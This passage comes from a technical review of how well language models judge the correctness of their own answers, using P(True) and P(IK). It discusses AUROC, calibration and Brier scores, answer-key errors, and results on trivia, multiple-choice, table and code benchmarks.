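3. They kept the functions for which passing tests covered at least half the lines.
4. They gave the model the file up to the function's name and description, had it write the rest, and ran the tests on the result.

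This gave 8,000 functions, which they split into 6,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The tests provide labels without human grading, but the labels are imperfect. A faulty function can pass if the tests never run the faulty lines, and a reasonable function can fail if the description left out something the tests expect. Public repositories are also likely to be in pretraining text, and about 10% of the pretraining text for Kadavath and colleagues' models was code. Someone repeating this today should use functions written after the model's training data ends. Completing a function inside an existing project also differs from the self-contained exercises common in tuning data, though whether it differs enough to count as a separate task is a matter of judgement.

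Questions about events after the training cutoff are the surest way to avoid earlier exposure. The cutoff to use is the later of the pretraining and tuning cutoffs, because tuning examples can contain newer facts. But the model can't know the answers to these questions and will get nearly all of them wrong, which makes the results hard to use for reasons explained below. It is better to give the model an article published after the cutoff and ask about its contents. The answer is then in the prompt, but neither the article nor the question can have been in the training data.

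### Wrong labels look like overconfidence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 92 right and has an average P(True) of 0.92. If the answer key wrongly rejects four of the correct answers, measured accuracy falls to 88% and the model looks overconfident by four points.

The damage to AUROC is larger. Say that P(True) separates the model's right and wrong answers with a true AUROC of 0.90. The key now lists 12 errors, but four of them are really correct answers, and on average these score no lower than the other correct ones. The measured AUROC is therefore about

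$$\frac{8\times0.90+4\times0.50}{12}\approx0.77$$

Mistakes in the answer key matter more for better models, because real errors become rarer while these mistakes don't. Meyer and colleagues found such mistakes in a September 2026 audit of TriviaQA labels. An audit should cover all the answers the key rejects and some of those it accepts, because rechecking only the rejected ones can raise measured accuracy but never lower it.

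Generated arithmetic avoids most of these mistakes, but the scoring script still has to treat "28,347" and "28347" as the same number. Kadavath and colleagues' fixed prompt contains both forms.

### Very hard and very easy tasks look calibrated

Kadavath and colleagues' smaller models got almost every GSM8K, HumanEval and arithmetic question wrong, so a P(True) near zero for every answer was nearly always right. Only for this reason did the models look well calibrated on these tasks and have low Brier scores.

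A model that solves 3 problems in 100 and gives every answer a score of 0.03 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.029. Suppose a second model solves half the problems. It gives half its answers a score of 0.8, and 80% of those are correct. It gives the other half a score of 0.2, and 20% of those are correct. Its ECE is also 0, but its Brier score is 0.16, which is much worse, even though only the second model's scores help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

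A simple correction is to compare the Brier score with what a constant score equal to the accuracy $a$ would earn, which is $a(1-a)$:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier}}{a(1-a)}$$

The first model gets 0 and the second gets 0.36. Scores need the same correction when a model gets nearly everything right, which is now the more common problem. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model solves 93.5% of GSM8K, so a constant P(True) of 0.935 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.061 without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

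### Too few errors make AUROC unreliable

AUROC compares correct answers with incorrect ones, so it is only as reliable as the smaller of the two groups allows. Hanley and McNeil published a formula for its standard error in 1982. For a true AUROC of $A$, with $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ incorrect answers, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random correct answers both score higher than a random incorrect one, and $Q_2$ is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than two random incorrect ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$.

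At $A=0.80$, $Q_1$ is 0.667, $Q_2$ is 0.711 and $A^2$ is 0.64. DeepSeek Flash gave 90 correct answers and 9 incorrect ones in Meyer and colleagues' test. With those counts, the numerator is $0.16+89\times0.0267+8\times0.0711\approx3.10$ and the denominator is $90\times9=810$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{3.10/810}\approx0.06$. With 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, it is $\sqrt{48.95/250{,}000}\approx0.014$.

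| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Standard error | Rough 95% range around 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 | 0.062 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 900 | 9 | 0.055 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 49 | 0.045 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.020 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.014 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

When the model makes only nine errors, collecting ten times as many correct answers barely improves the estimate. Harder questions help more, and 99 questions with about as many wrong answers as right ones give a better estimate than 909 questions with nine errors. Generated arithmetic has another advantage here, because the researcher can lengthen the numbers until the model gets about half the answers wrong.

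Comparing two models takes even more data. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.062 and the two are independent, the standard error of their difference is 0.088, so they would have to differ by about 0.17 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per model, a difference of about 0.04 is enough. A base model and its tuned version usually answer the same questions, so their AUROCs aren't independent. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling the questions with replacement a few thousand times and recomputing both AUROCs each time to see how much the difference varies.

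Studies that sample several answers to each question should resample whole questions rather than individual answers, since 30 answers to one question provide much less information than one answer to each of 30 questions.

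## How well base models judge their own answers, task by task

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) only on base models, which had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA, Lambada, arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval, and then judged its own answers. The researchers also ran a brief experiment with an RLHF model but didn't have it judge its own answers, and they warn that some of their methods may not work as well on tuned models.

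The 52B model's scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones with both prompts described earlier, but only the prompt with 20 graded examples gave reasonable calibration. Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. Kadavath and colleagues published these results as charts without tables of exact values, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their magnitude.

They also measured accuracy on just the answers to which a model gave a P(True) above 0.5. For the 52B model, these were right far more often than its answers overall. This was also true of code and school maths, where the fixed prompt did better than 20 graded examples on this measure. However, the measure ignores right answers that score below 0.5. A model with 20 right answers out of 100 could give only two of them, and no wrong ones, a score above 0.5 and reach 100% accuracy while rejecting the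 other 18.

### The judgement differs from task to task

To judge its answer on TriviaQA, the model has to recognise a fact, which may be easier than recalling it. A model that writes "James Monroe" when asked for the third president might still pick Thomas Jefferson when both names are in the prompt. This may be why comparison samples helped so much here. Kadavath and colleagues also found that the loss on the model's greedy answer, averaged over its tokens, tended to be lower when the answer was right.

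In Lambada, only the word the writer used counts as correct. In one of the study's examples, a message begins "Hi, Alan, this is ____", and the missing word, "Gloria", appears earlier in the passage. Other passages may allow several sensible words, and a model that accepts one the writer didn't choose will look overconfident.

Of all the tasks, arithmetic gives the model the least help in judging its answers. The model gives its verdict in a single token, so it can't work through the calculation in writing first, and checking a product is about as hard as computing it unless a shortcut exposes the mistake. The fixed prompt includes the question 33 * 849 with the wrong answer 28347 (the correct product is 28,017). Another answer, 1,490, which is in the prompt's list of brainstormed ideas, is obviously too small and has the wrong last digit. But 28347 is about the right size and ends in the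 right digit, so rejecting it takes the full calculation or a trick such as casting out nines. If most of a model's wrong answers are near misses like this, it's not surprising that almost all the arithmetic answers, right or wrong, scored above 0.5 with the fixed prompt.

On GSM8K the model judges a worked solution, so it can look for a bad step, but one bad step in a long solution is easy to miss. On HumanEval it has to predict whether a Python function will pass a set of tests without running them. Both tasks were hard for models of that period. Even the 52B model solved few GSM8K problems correctly in more than half of its 30 attempts at each, so the researchers sometimes had to lower the threshold for "knows the answer" from half the attempts to a quarter when they studied P(IK) on this task.

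Exact figures for each task exist only for P(IK), which the researchers got by training an extra output on questions that the model had already tried. They are still useful here, because some of the tasks were absent from that training. These are the AUROCs for the 52B model:

| Task | P(IK) trained on TriviaQA only | P(IK) trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
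| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions from GitHub | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The P(IK) score was trained only on TriviaQA in the first column, and on every task except GSM8K in the second. On tasks it wasn't trained on, its ranking of questions ranged from excellent (arithmetic) to weak (Lambada), and its calibration was often poor. On Lambada, the score trained on TriviaQA was far too low for almost every question. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would give.

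P(True) needs no training of this kind, so it can't overfit to trivia. But these numbers aren't directly comparable to a P(True) AUROC, because P(IK) ranks questions and P(True) ranks answers.

### Judging answers from other models

Kadavath and colleagues also had each of the four models judge answers from the other three. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers. Every model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

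The researchers' explanation is the one given earlier, that a model's own mistakes look plausible to it. Imagine a question on which a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and three wrong answers 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. When it samples a wrong answer, it usually picks the most likely one, so the average probability of its own wrong answers is

$$\frac{0.30^2+0.08^2+0.02^2}{0.40}\approx0.24$$

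If a person picked one of the three wrong answers at random, the model would give it an average probability of 0.13. The model gives its own wrong answers almost twice that probability.

But this can't explain the whole pattern. The 800M model's own answers were easier for it to judge than the 52B model's, so difficulty depended on the strength of the answering model as well as on whether a model was judging its own answers.

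A difference in which questions each model gets right could produce the same result. Suppose half the questions are easy, and a judge ignores the answers, giving every easy question a high score and every hard one a low score. A small model gets 40% of the easy questions right and none of the hard ones, while a large model gets 90% and 60%. The judge's AUROC is 0.81 on the small model's answers and 0.70 on the large model's. It is higher for the small model because all of that model's correct answers are to easy questions.

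Another experiment suggests that a good part of what these scores measure is question difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12B models with different pretraining data, A and B, and looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one of them got right (650 for A and 826 for B). Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on the ones only B got right. Model B averaged 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on the ones only A got right. The scores did reflect each model's own abilities to some extent, but the difference was only about 0.06.

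In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were right. Neither had an advantage on its own answers, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Both models were trained on labeled answers, so the result doesn't directly describe a prompted P(True), but it agrees with the 2022 finding that a more capable judge does better whoever wrote the answer.

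### Does checking improve faster than answering?

Kadavath and colleagues conclude that checking an answer has an advantage over producing one, and that the advantage grows with scale. They base this partly on the gap between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on answers with P(True) above 0.5, which grew with model size. They also found that larger models were better at judging their own answers, even though better models should produce answers that are harder to judge.

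The first piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference depends on overall accuracy even if the ability to judge stays the same. Let $a$ be the model's overall accuracy, $t$ the share of its right answers that score above 0.5, and $f$ the share of its wrong answers that do. The odds that an answer above 0.5 is right are

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

Let's hold the ability to judge constant at $t=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, and change only the accuracy:

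| Overall accuracy | Accuracy of answers above 0.5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 |
| 20% | 50% | 30 |
| 33% | 67% | 33 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 80% | 94% | 14 |

If a series of models improved from 5% to 33% accuracy, the gain would almost triple even if their judgement did not improve. The small models got almost everything wrong on tasks like GSM8K and HumanEval, so some of the growing gap on those tasks must come from this effect.

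The Brier score doesn't reliably show whether self-evaluation improves with model size either. Small models get low Brier scores on hard tasks by rejecting every answer, so the score didn't fall on HumanEval as models grew, even if larger models judged their answers better.

The second piece of evidence, the rising AUROC on a model's own answers, is better because it can't come from blanket rejection, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. But the smallest models produced few right answers on the hard tasks, which makes their AUROCs noisy, and larger models may simply be better at telling easy questions from hard ones.

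Answering and judging answers also can't be compared on a common scale. If accuracy rises from 10% to 40% while AUROC rises from 0.6 to 0.8, it isn't clear which ability has improved faster. The results support the claim that larger base models are better at judging their own answers, but they don't establish that judging improves faster than answering. A cleaner test would have each model choose among several of its own answers to the same question, which holds the difficulty fixed.

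### Later tests on open base models

The 2022 pattern has mostly not held up in open base models of up to 30 billion parameters. Later researchers usually found that P(True) ranked answers only slightly better than chance, and sometimes worse.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) has the closest repeat of the 2022 set-up. The researchers tested Meta's untuned OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and about 8,000 from CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage. Their P(True) prompt contained comparison samples and solved examples, but limited computing power led them to use ten solved examples instead of the original 20.

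"Semantic Uncertainty" compares P(True) with the measure it introduces, semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the probability is across the groups. With the 30B model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. P(True) did so much worse that the paper leaves it off one of its main charts to avoid stretching the scale.

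*Generating with Confidence* (2023) gives exact figures for the 13-billion-parameter versions of OPT and LLaMA. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question, had GPT-3.5 grade them against a reference answer, and took their P(True) prompts from the two earlier studies.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested newer base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used the original True/False prompt without solved examples and did not restrict the length of the answers. The answers came from greedy decoding, which probably made them harder to judge. Besides P(True), they tried several scores based on the answer's tokens, including the probability of its least likely token.

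The table gives AUROCs from these two studies. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and Natural Questions are real Google searches. The maths questions are word problems from a set that Orgad and colleagues call Math.

| Base model | Task | P(True) | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.77 (semantic entropy) |
| LLaMA 13B | CoQA | 0.55 | 0.73 (semantic entropy) |
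| LLaMA 13B | Natural Questions | 0.56 | 0.70 (semantic entropy) |
| OPT 13B | TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.86 (semantic entropy) |
| OPT 13B | CoQA | 0.46 | 0.72 (semantic entropy) |
| OPT 13B | Natural Questions | 0.47 | 0.79 (semantic entropy) |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.82 (least likely token) |
| Mistral 7B | Maths problems | 0.56 | 0.82 (least likely token) |
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.73 (least likely token) |
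| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.79 (least likely token) |
| Llama 3 8B | Maths problems | 0.53 | 0.75 (least likely token) |
| Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 0.52 | 0.62 (least likely token) |

OPT's AUROCs are below 0.5 on all three tasks, so it tended to give its wrong answers a higher "True" probability than its right ones. With thousands of questions per task, this isn't due to chance. OPT's "True" probability must depend on something other than correctness, but the study doesn't identify what. Across all ten datasets that Orgad and colleagues used, P(True) had an average AUROC of about 0.54 for both models.

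The 2024 paper *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* adds results on GSM8K and MMLU for two untuned models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. The researchers discarded the least confident answers first and measured how quickly the quality of the rest improved. In most cases, P(True) was no better than discarding answers at random. The probability of the whole answer, a much simpler score, was the best method on MMLU for Stable LM and the second best for Mistral.

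None of these results measures the calibration of P(True). Later evidence on calibration is more favorable but narrower. The six open base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU were fairly well calibrated. But they were judging the exam's own options, only one in four of which is correct, so a model could get a low ECE by scoring every option near 0.25 without being able to tell correct options from incorrect ones.

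### Are the later models too small?

The LM-Polygraph researchers suggest that their models may be too small for the self-knowledge Kadavath and colleagues saw in larger ones. This fits the 2022 finding that self-evaluation improves with size. The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, since the clearest separation in 2022 came from the 52B model and no later P(True) test on models' own answers used a base model above 30B.

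However, parameter count is a poor measure of what a model knows. Meta says it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while the 52B model was trained on 850 billion. The tuned Gemma 3 4B is smaller than all the base models in the table, yet Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.775 for it on TriviaQA. A small model can evidently give a useful verdict, although tuning may have taught Gemma to answer the question as asked.

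*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) also casts doubt on size as the explanation. The researchers compared models from Ministral 3 3B to GPT-OSS-120B on three question-answering datasets and found that ranking quality didn't depend systematically on size. This is only indirect evidence about base models, because OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B only in tuned form and the others are probably tuned too. The comparison uses each model's best method on each dataset, which could hide a weakness that small models have with any single method.

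The prompt is another possible explanation, at least for Mistral and Llama 3. Without solved examples, a base model has to infer from the wording alone that it should continue with a considered verdict. Even the "zero-shot" prompt of 2022 included six completed judgements. The form of the answer probably matters too. When Orgad and colleagues built P(True) around the short answer extracted from the model's longer reply, Llama 3 8B's average AUROC over the ten datasets rose from 0.54 to 0.59, while Mistral's barely changed.

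OPT did badly even with ten solved examples and comparison samples, so the prompt doesn't explain its failure. The most likely explanation is that a base model has to know enough to recognise a wrong answer, and the prompt has to get it to use that knowledge when it chooses between "True" and "False". OPT may lack the knowledge, while Mistral and Llama 3 seem mainly to fail to use it. Running the original 20-example prompt with comparison samples on a current base model of 70 billion parameters or more would test this.

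### Knowledge that the verdict doesn't use

The table shows that Mistral and Llama 3 contain information about whether their answers are right. Ranking Mistral's TriviaQA answers by their least likely token scores 0.82, while ranking them by the model's own judgment of whether they are true scores 0.57. The token score requires no graded answers and no second call to the model.

Orgad and colleagues found more information about correctness in the models' internal activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, on up to 10,000 graded answers per dataset. At the last token of the exact answer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.96 on maths problems for Mistral 7B, and 0.82 and 0.96 for Llama 3 8B.

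Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset worked on held-out datasets only if they needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Where the skills differed, it was no better than scores computed from the model's output probabilities. Part of the probe's success on familiar tasks may come from learning which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong, as the trivia-trained P(IK) score seems to have done.

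*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B, which it treats as base models, could predict the score that another language model would give their open-ended answers. It found that this ability was largely present before any targeted training. Training on 160 examples labeled by GPT-5.4 then improved calibration on held-out questions from three benchmarks without reducing the quality of the answers.

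The target in this experiment was a judge's opinion of an open-ended answer, not whether a factual answer was correct, so it doesn't test P(True). The researchers also trained only once per condition, so the size of the improvement could change with another run. On a new factual task with no graded answers, the token probabilities of a short answer currently predict a small base model's mistakes better than the model's own judgment of the answer does.

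## How well preference-tuned models judge their own answers

Tuned chat models vary widely in how well they judge their own answers. In the studies below, AUROC ranges from 0.36, for a small chat model on questions that invite misconceptions, to 0.96, for Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia. Calibration is usually poor, even where AUROC is high. None of these studies compares a tuned model's P(True) with its base version's, so they can't show what the tuning changed.

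### Trivia

An early test came from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They compared several confidence scores for gpt-3.5-turbo, the RLHF-tuned model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from a set named SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. They had no token probabilities for this model, so they estimated P(True) by sampling the True/False verdict. These are the calibration errors (ECE):

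| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), from sampled verdicts | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Percentage written with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Percentage written in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses, each with a percentage | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

The table supports a narrower claim than Tian and colleagues' conclusion that large tuned models often express better-calibrated confidence in writing than through their probabilities. A percentage written in a second turn was about as badly calibrated as P(True), and worse on SciQ. Calibration improved greatly when the model wrote the number together with its answer, or listed four guesses and rated each one. The four guesses probably help in the same way as comparison samples, by showing the model alternatives before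 it gives a number.

The study also reports an "AUC" of 0.826 for P(True) on TriviaQA. This is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, not an AUROC. The curve shows the accuracy of the model's most confident answers as the share of answers included grows. Random confidence scores would give an area about equal to the model's overall accuracy, so a model that gets 83% of the questions right can reach about 0.83 without any ability to rank its answers.

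P(True) scores in this test were probably almost all close to 0 or 1. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, ECE and the Brier score both equal the share of wrong verdicts. After temperature scaling, the two were nearly equal on every task: 0.159 and 0.165 on TriviaQA, 0.309 and 0.309 on SciQ, and 0.471 and 0.476 on TruthfulQA. Scaling also barely changed ECE, which is consistent with such scores because it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. If so, gpt-3.5-turbo almost always repeated the same verdict on a given answer, and that verdict was wrong for about 16% of its TriviaQA answers and 47% of its TruthfulQA answers.

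Newer models do much better on trivia. Meyer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 TriviaQA questions in September 2026. For P(True), they used a number the model wrote in a second call, and they compared it with a number the model wrote alongside its answer.

| Model and score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, written P(True) | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.061 |
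| Claude Sonnet 5, written with the answer | 0.937 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek Flash, written P(True) | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek Flash, written with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Sonnet made eight errors and DeepSeek nine. By the Hanley and McNeil formula, the standard error for written P(True) is about 0.02 for Sonnet and 0.03 for DeepSeek. Both models rank their answers far better than chance, but the test is too small to show which model or which score ranks better.

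DeepSeek answered 91% of the questions correctly, so assigning every answer a 0.91 probability of being correct would have given a Brier score of 0.083, better than the 0.132 from its P(True) estimates.

Xie and colleagues measured a much lower score, 0.775, for Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA. Gemma is a far smaller model and its score came from token probabilities, so either difference could explain the gap.

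### Right answers that the grading rejected

These trivia results would look much worse if Meyer and colleagues had not checked the labels. They first graded answers by matching them against TriviaQA's lists of accepted answers, which put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86% and Sonnet's at 88%. They then read every rejected answer.

Some rejected answers differed from the accepted one only in form, such as "Hazell" and "James Hazell". In another case, the answer key wrongly listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model had correctly answered eight. The researchers corrected four labels for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet, and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries.

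In the audit, 5 of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and 4 of Sonnet's 12 weren't clear errors. If those answers had scores like the other correct ones, the original labels would have lowered DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.92 to about 0.77 and Sonnet's from 0.96 to about 0.81. Anyone using those labels could have concluded that the models were only moderately good at judging their own answers. The audit covered only answers marked wrong, so it could only raise the measured accuracy.

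Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. This should prevent most grading errors caused by differences in wording, but not those caused by mistakes in the answer key.

Model graders also make errors. In a second experiment, Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 biographical claims and Sonnet check them against Wikipedia. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted. The researchers read those 20 and relabeled 15 as "supported" or "insufficient evidence".

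### Multiple-choice science and misconceptions

On multiple-choice exams, a researcher can compare P(True) with the likelihood of the chosen option, which needs no second prompt. Phalod did this with the 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge and with a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Phalod took the option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one, and then computed P(True) for that option from token probabilities.

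For an option with $L$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$, Phalod used two scores:

$$s_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(t_j\mid q,t_{<j}),\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{L}$$

A softmax then turns the options' scores into probabilities, and the highest one is the confidence. Summing and averaging the token log-probabilities can lead to very different results. Suppose one option has two tokens and a total log-probability of −4, and another has eight tokens and a total of −12. Summing gives the short option the higher score, with a confidence above 0.999. Averaging gives the long option the higher score (−1.5 against −2), with a confidence of 0.62.

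The table gives AUROCs for the four tuned models, with the ECE of P(True) in the last column.

| Model | Exam | Average likelihood | Summed likelihood | P(True) | ECE of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.351 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ARC-Challenge | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 | 0.307 |
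| TinyLlama 1.1B | ARC-Challenge | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.538 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 | 0.591 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 | 0.340 |

For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) beats average likelihood by 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37), but average likelihood is a weak baseline there because it barely beats chance. The gain over summed likelihood is only 0.13, and on TruthfulQA summed likelihood beats P(True) by 0.075.

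Even that comparison isn't quite like for like. P(True) was used to judge the option with the highest average likelihood, while summed likelihood was used to judge the option with the highest sum, which was sometimes a different one. The study didn't include the natural combination, which would be to ask the model whether the option with the highest sum was correct.

If a system may decline to answer but must keep its error rate to 10%, ranking with P(True) lets Qwen2.5 7B answer 46% of ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 33% for summed likelihood and under 1% for average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, P(True) lets it answer only 0.3% of questions, compared with 12% for summed likelihood.

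The result on TruthfulQA is probably poor because its wrong options are common misconceptions. A model that picks one because its training text often repeats it will probably also call it true. Phalod offers a similar interpretation but points out that the two exams differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't establish that this is the cause.

Good ranking didn't bring good calibration here either. Qwen2.5 7B answered 60.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, so a constant score of 0.602 would give a Brier score of 0.240. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886 but a Brier score of 0.238, because its scores were far enough from how often the answers were correct to cancel almost all of its advantage in ranking.

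DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B had no preference-tuning step of its own after the distillation, so its poor results are weak evidence about preference tuning.

### How much the wording matters

Rewording the confidence question can change the score even when the answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues kept the 99 questions and answers fixed and asked for confidence again. They asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and separately for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from 1.

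Rewording changed the scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and moved between four and nine of the 99 answers across a threshold of 0.8. A system that shows answers above the threshold and sends the rest to a person would handle those answers differently. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with the first rewording and to 0.909 with the second, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.920 to 0.944 with the first. With so few errors, AUROC changes of this size could be due to chance.

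The study has no control that repeats the original prompt. The researchers ran DeepSeek's self-evaluation at temperature 0, which removes most random variation, so the wording probably caused its changes. They ran Sonnet at the provider's default setting, so some of its changes may be sampling noise.

Phalod also tried a second wording, which differs only in an opening sentence that presents the task as an audit of an answer. Changing the wording moved AUROC by at most 0.026 on ARC-Challenge, but on TruthfulQA it moved Qwen2.5 1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620. Average likelihood scored 0.611 for that model, so P(True) did worse than average likelihood with one wording and slightly better with the other. Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed on either benchmark.

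Someone starting on a new task has no labels to identify the better wording, but they can measure how much the scores change between two or three wordings. If the changes are large, they can be suspicious of P(True).

### Questions about tables

Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, compared five confidence scores for five models answering questions about tables. The test used 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables from WikiTableQuestions and 836 harder questions from TableBench, which include numerical reasoning, fact checking and data analysis. To get P(True), Voss let the model answer and then asked "Is your answer correct?" in a separate turn. The written confidence is a percentage the model gave with its answer.

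The table gives the AUROCs. Voss didn't run P(True) for GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 on WikiTableQuestions.

| Model | WikiTableQuestions: P(True) | WikiTableQuestions: written | TableBench: P(True) | TableBench: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not run | 0.522 | 0.768 | 0.723 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.608 | 0.664 | 0.699 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.507 | 0.812 | 0.423 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.568 | 0.523 | 0.624 | 0.697 |
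| DeepSeek-V3 | not run | 0.543 | 0.623 | 0.675 |

P(True) never exceeded an AUROC of 0.61 on WikiTableQuestions, but it reached 0.768 with GPT-4o on TableBench. Voss's conclusion that P(True) and written confidence don't work for questions about tables is therefore fair for P(True) on WikiTableQuestions but too strong for TableBench.

Voss's own method gives the model the same table in four file formats and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence score. On TableBench, it scored between 0.776 and 0.852 and beat P(True) on all four models that had both scores. On WikiTableQuestions, adding P(True) to this agreement score raised AUROC by only 0.007 to 0.013.

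On WikiTableQuestions, Gemini answered 74.5% of the questions correctly in the P(True) run, but its scores averaged 0.511, with an ECE of 0.240. A script that returned 0.5 for every answer would have produced an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of 0.245. This doesn't prove that anything went wrong, but Gemini's written confidence averaged 0.889 on the same set and ranked answers well. It would be worth checking whether the script read Gemini's verdicts properly before concluding that Gemini can't judge its answers.

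The WikiTableQuestions comparison is also weakened because the two methods used different prompts and produced different answers. Gemini's accuracy was 65.5% when it wrote its confidence with the answer and 74.5% when it answered first, so the two AUROCs describe different sets of answers. On TableBench each model's accuracy was the same for both methods, which makes those results easier to compare. Written confidence had a higher AUROC there for every model except GPT-4o.

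P(True) was also badly calibrated on TableBench. GPT-4o mini got 26.7% of the questions right, and its P(True) had an ECE of 0.633, which is possible only if most scores were close to 1. On WikiTableQuestions, the average score was below the accuracy for all three models, so the direction of the error depended on the task.

### Code

On code, P(True) often did better than written percentages, the reverse of the 2023 trivia result. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, on five sets of problems. The model wrote its code at temperature 0 and then judged it in a separate prompt. P(True) was the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

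Their main results use the skill score rather than AUROC. A skill score of 0 means the model's scores do no better than a constant score equal to its accuracy. They also report skill after Platt scaling, which uses graded answers to fit a multiplier and an offset for the log-odds. This removes most of the calibration error, so the remaining skill roughly indicates whether the scores separate right code from wrong code.

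| Task | Problems | Solved | ECE | Skill | Skill after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 164 | 64.6% | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Python functions (MBPP) | 880 | 72.0% | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Completing a line in a real project | 1,988 | 33.2% | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| One-line bug repairs (Defects4J) | 120 | 19.2% | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| One-line bug repairs (SStubs) | 3,000 | 20.3% | 0.23 | −0.34 | 0.01 |

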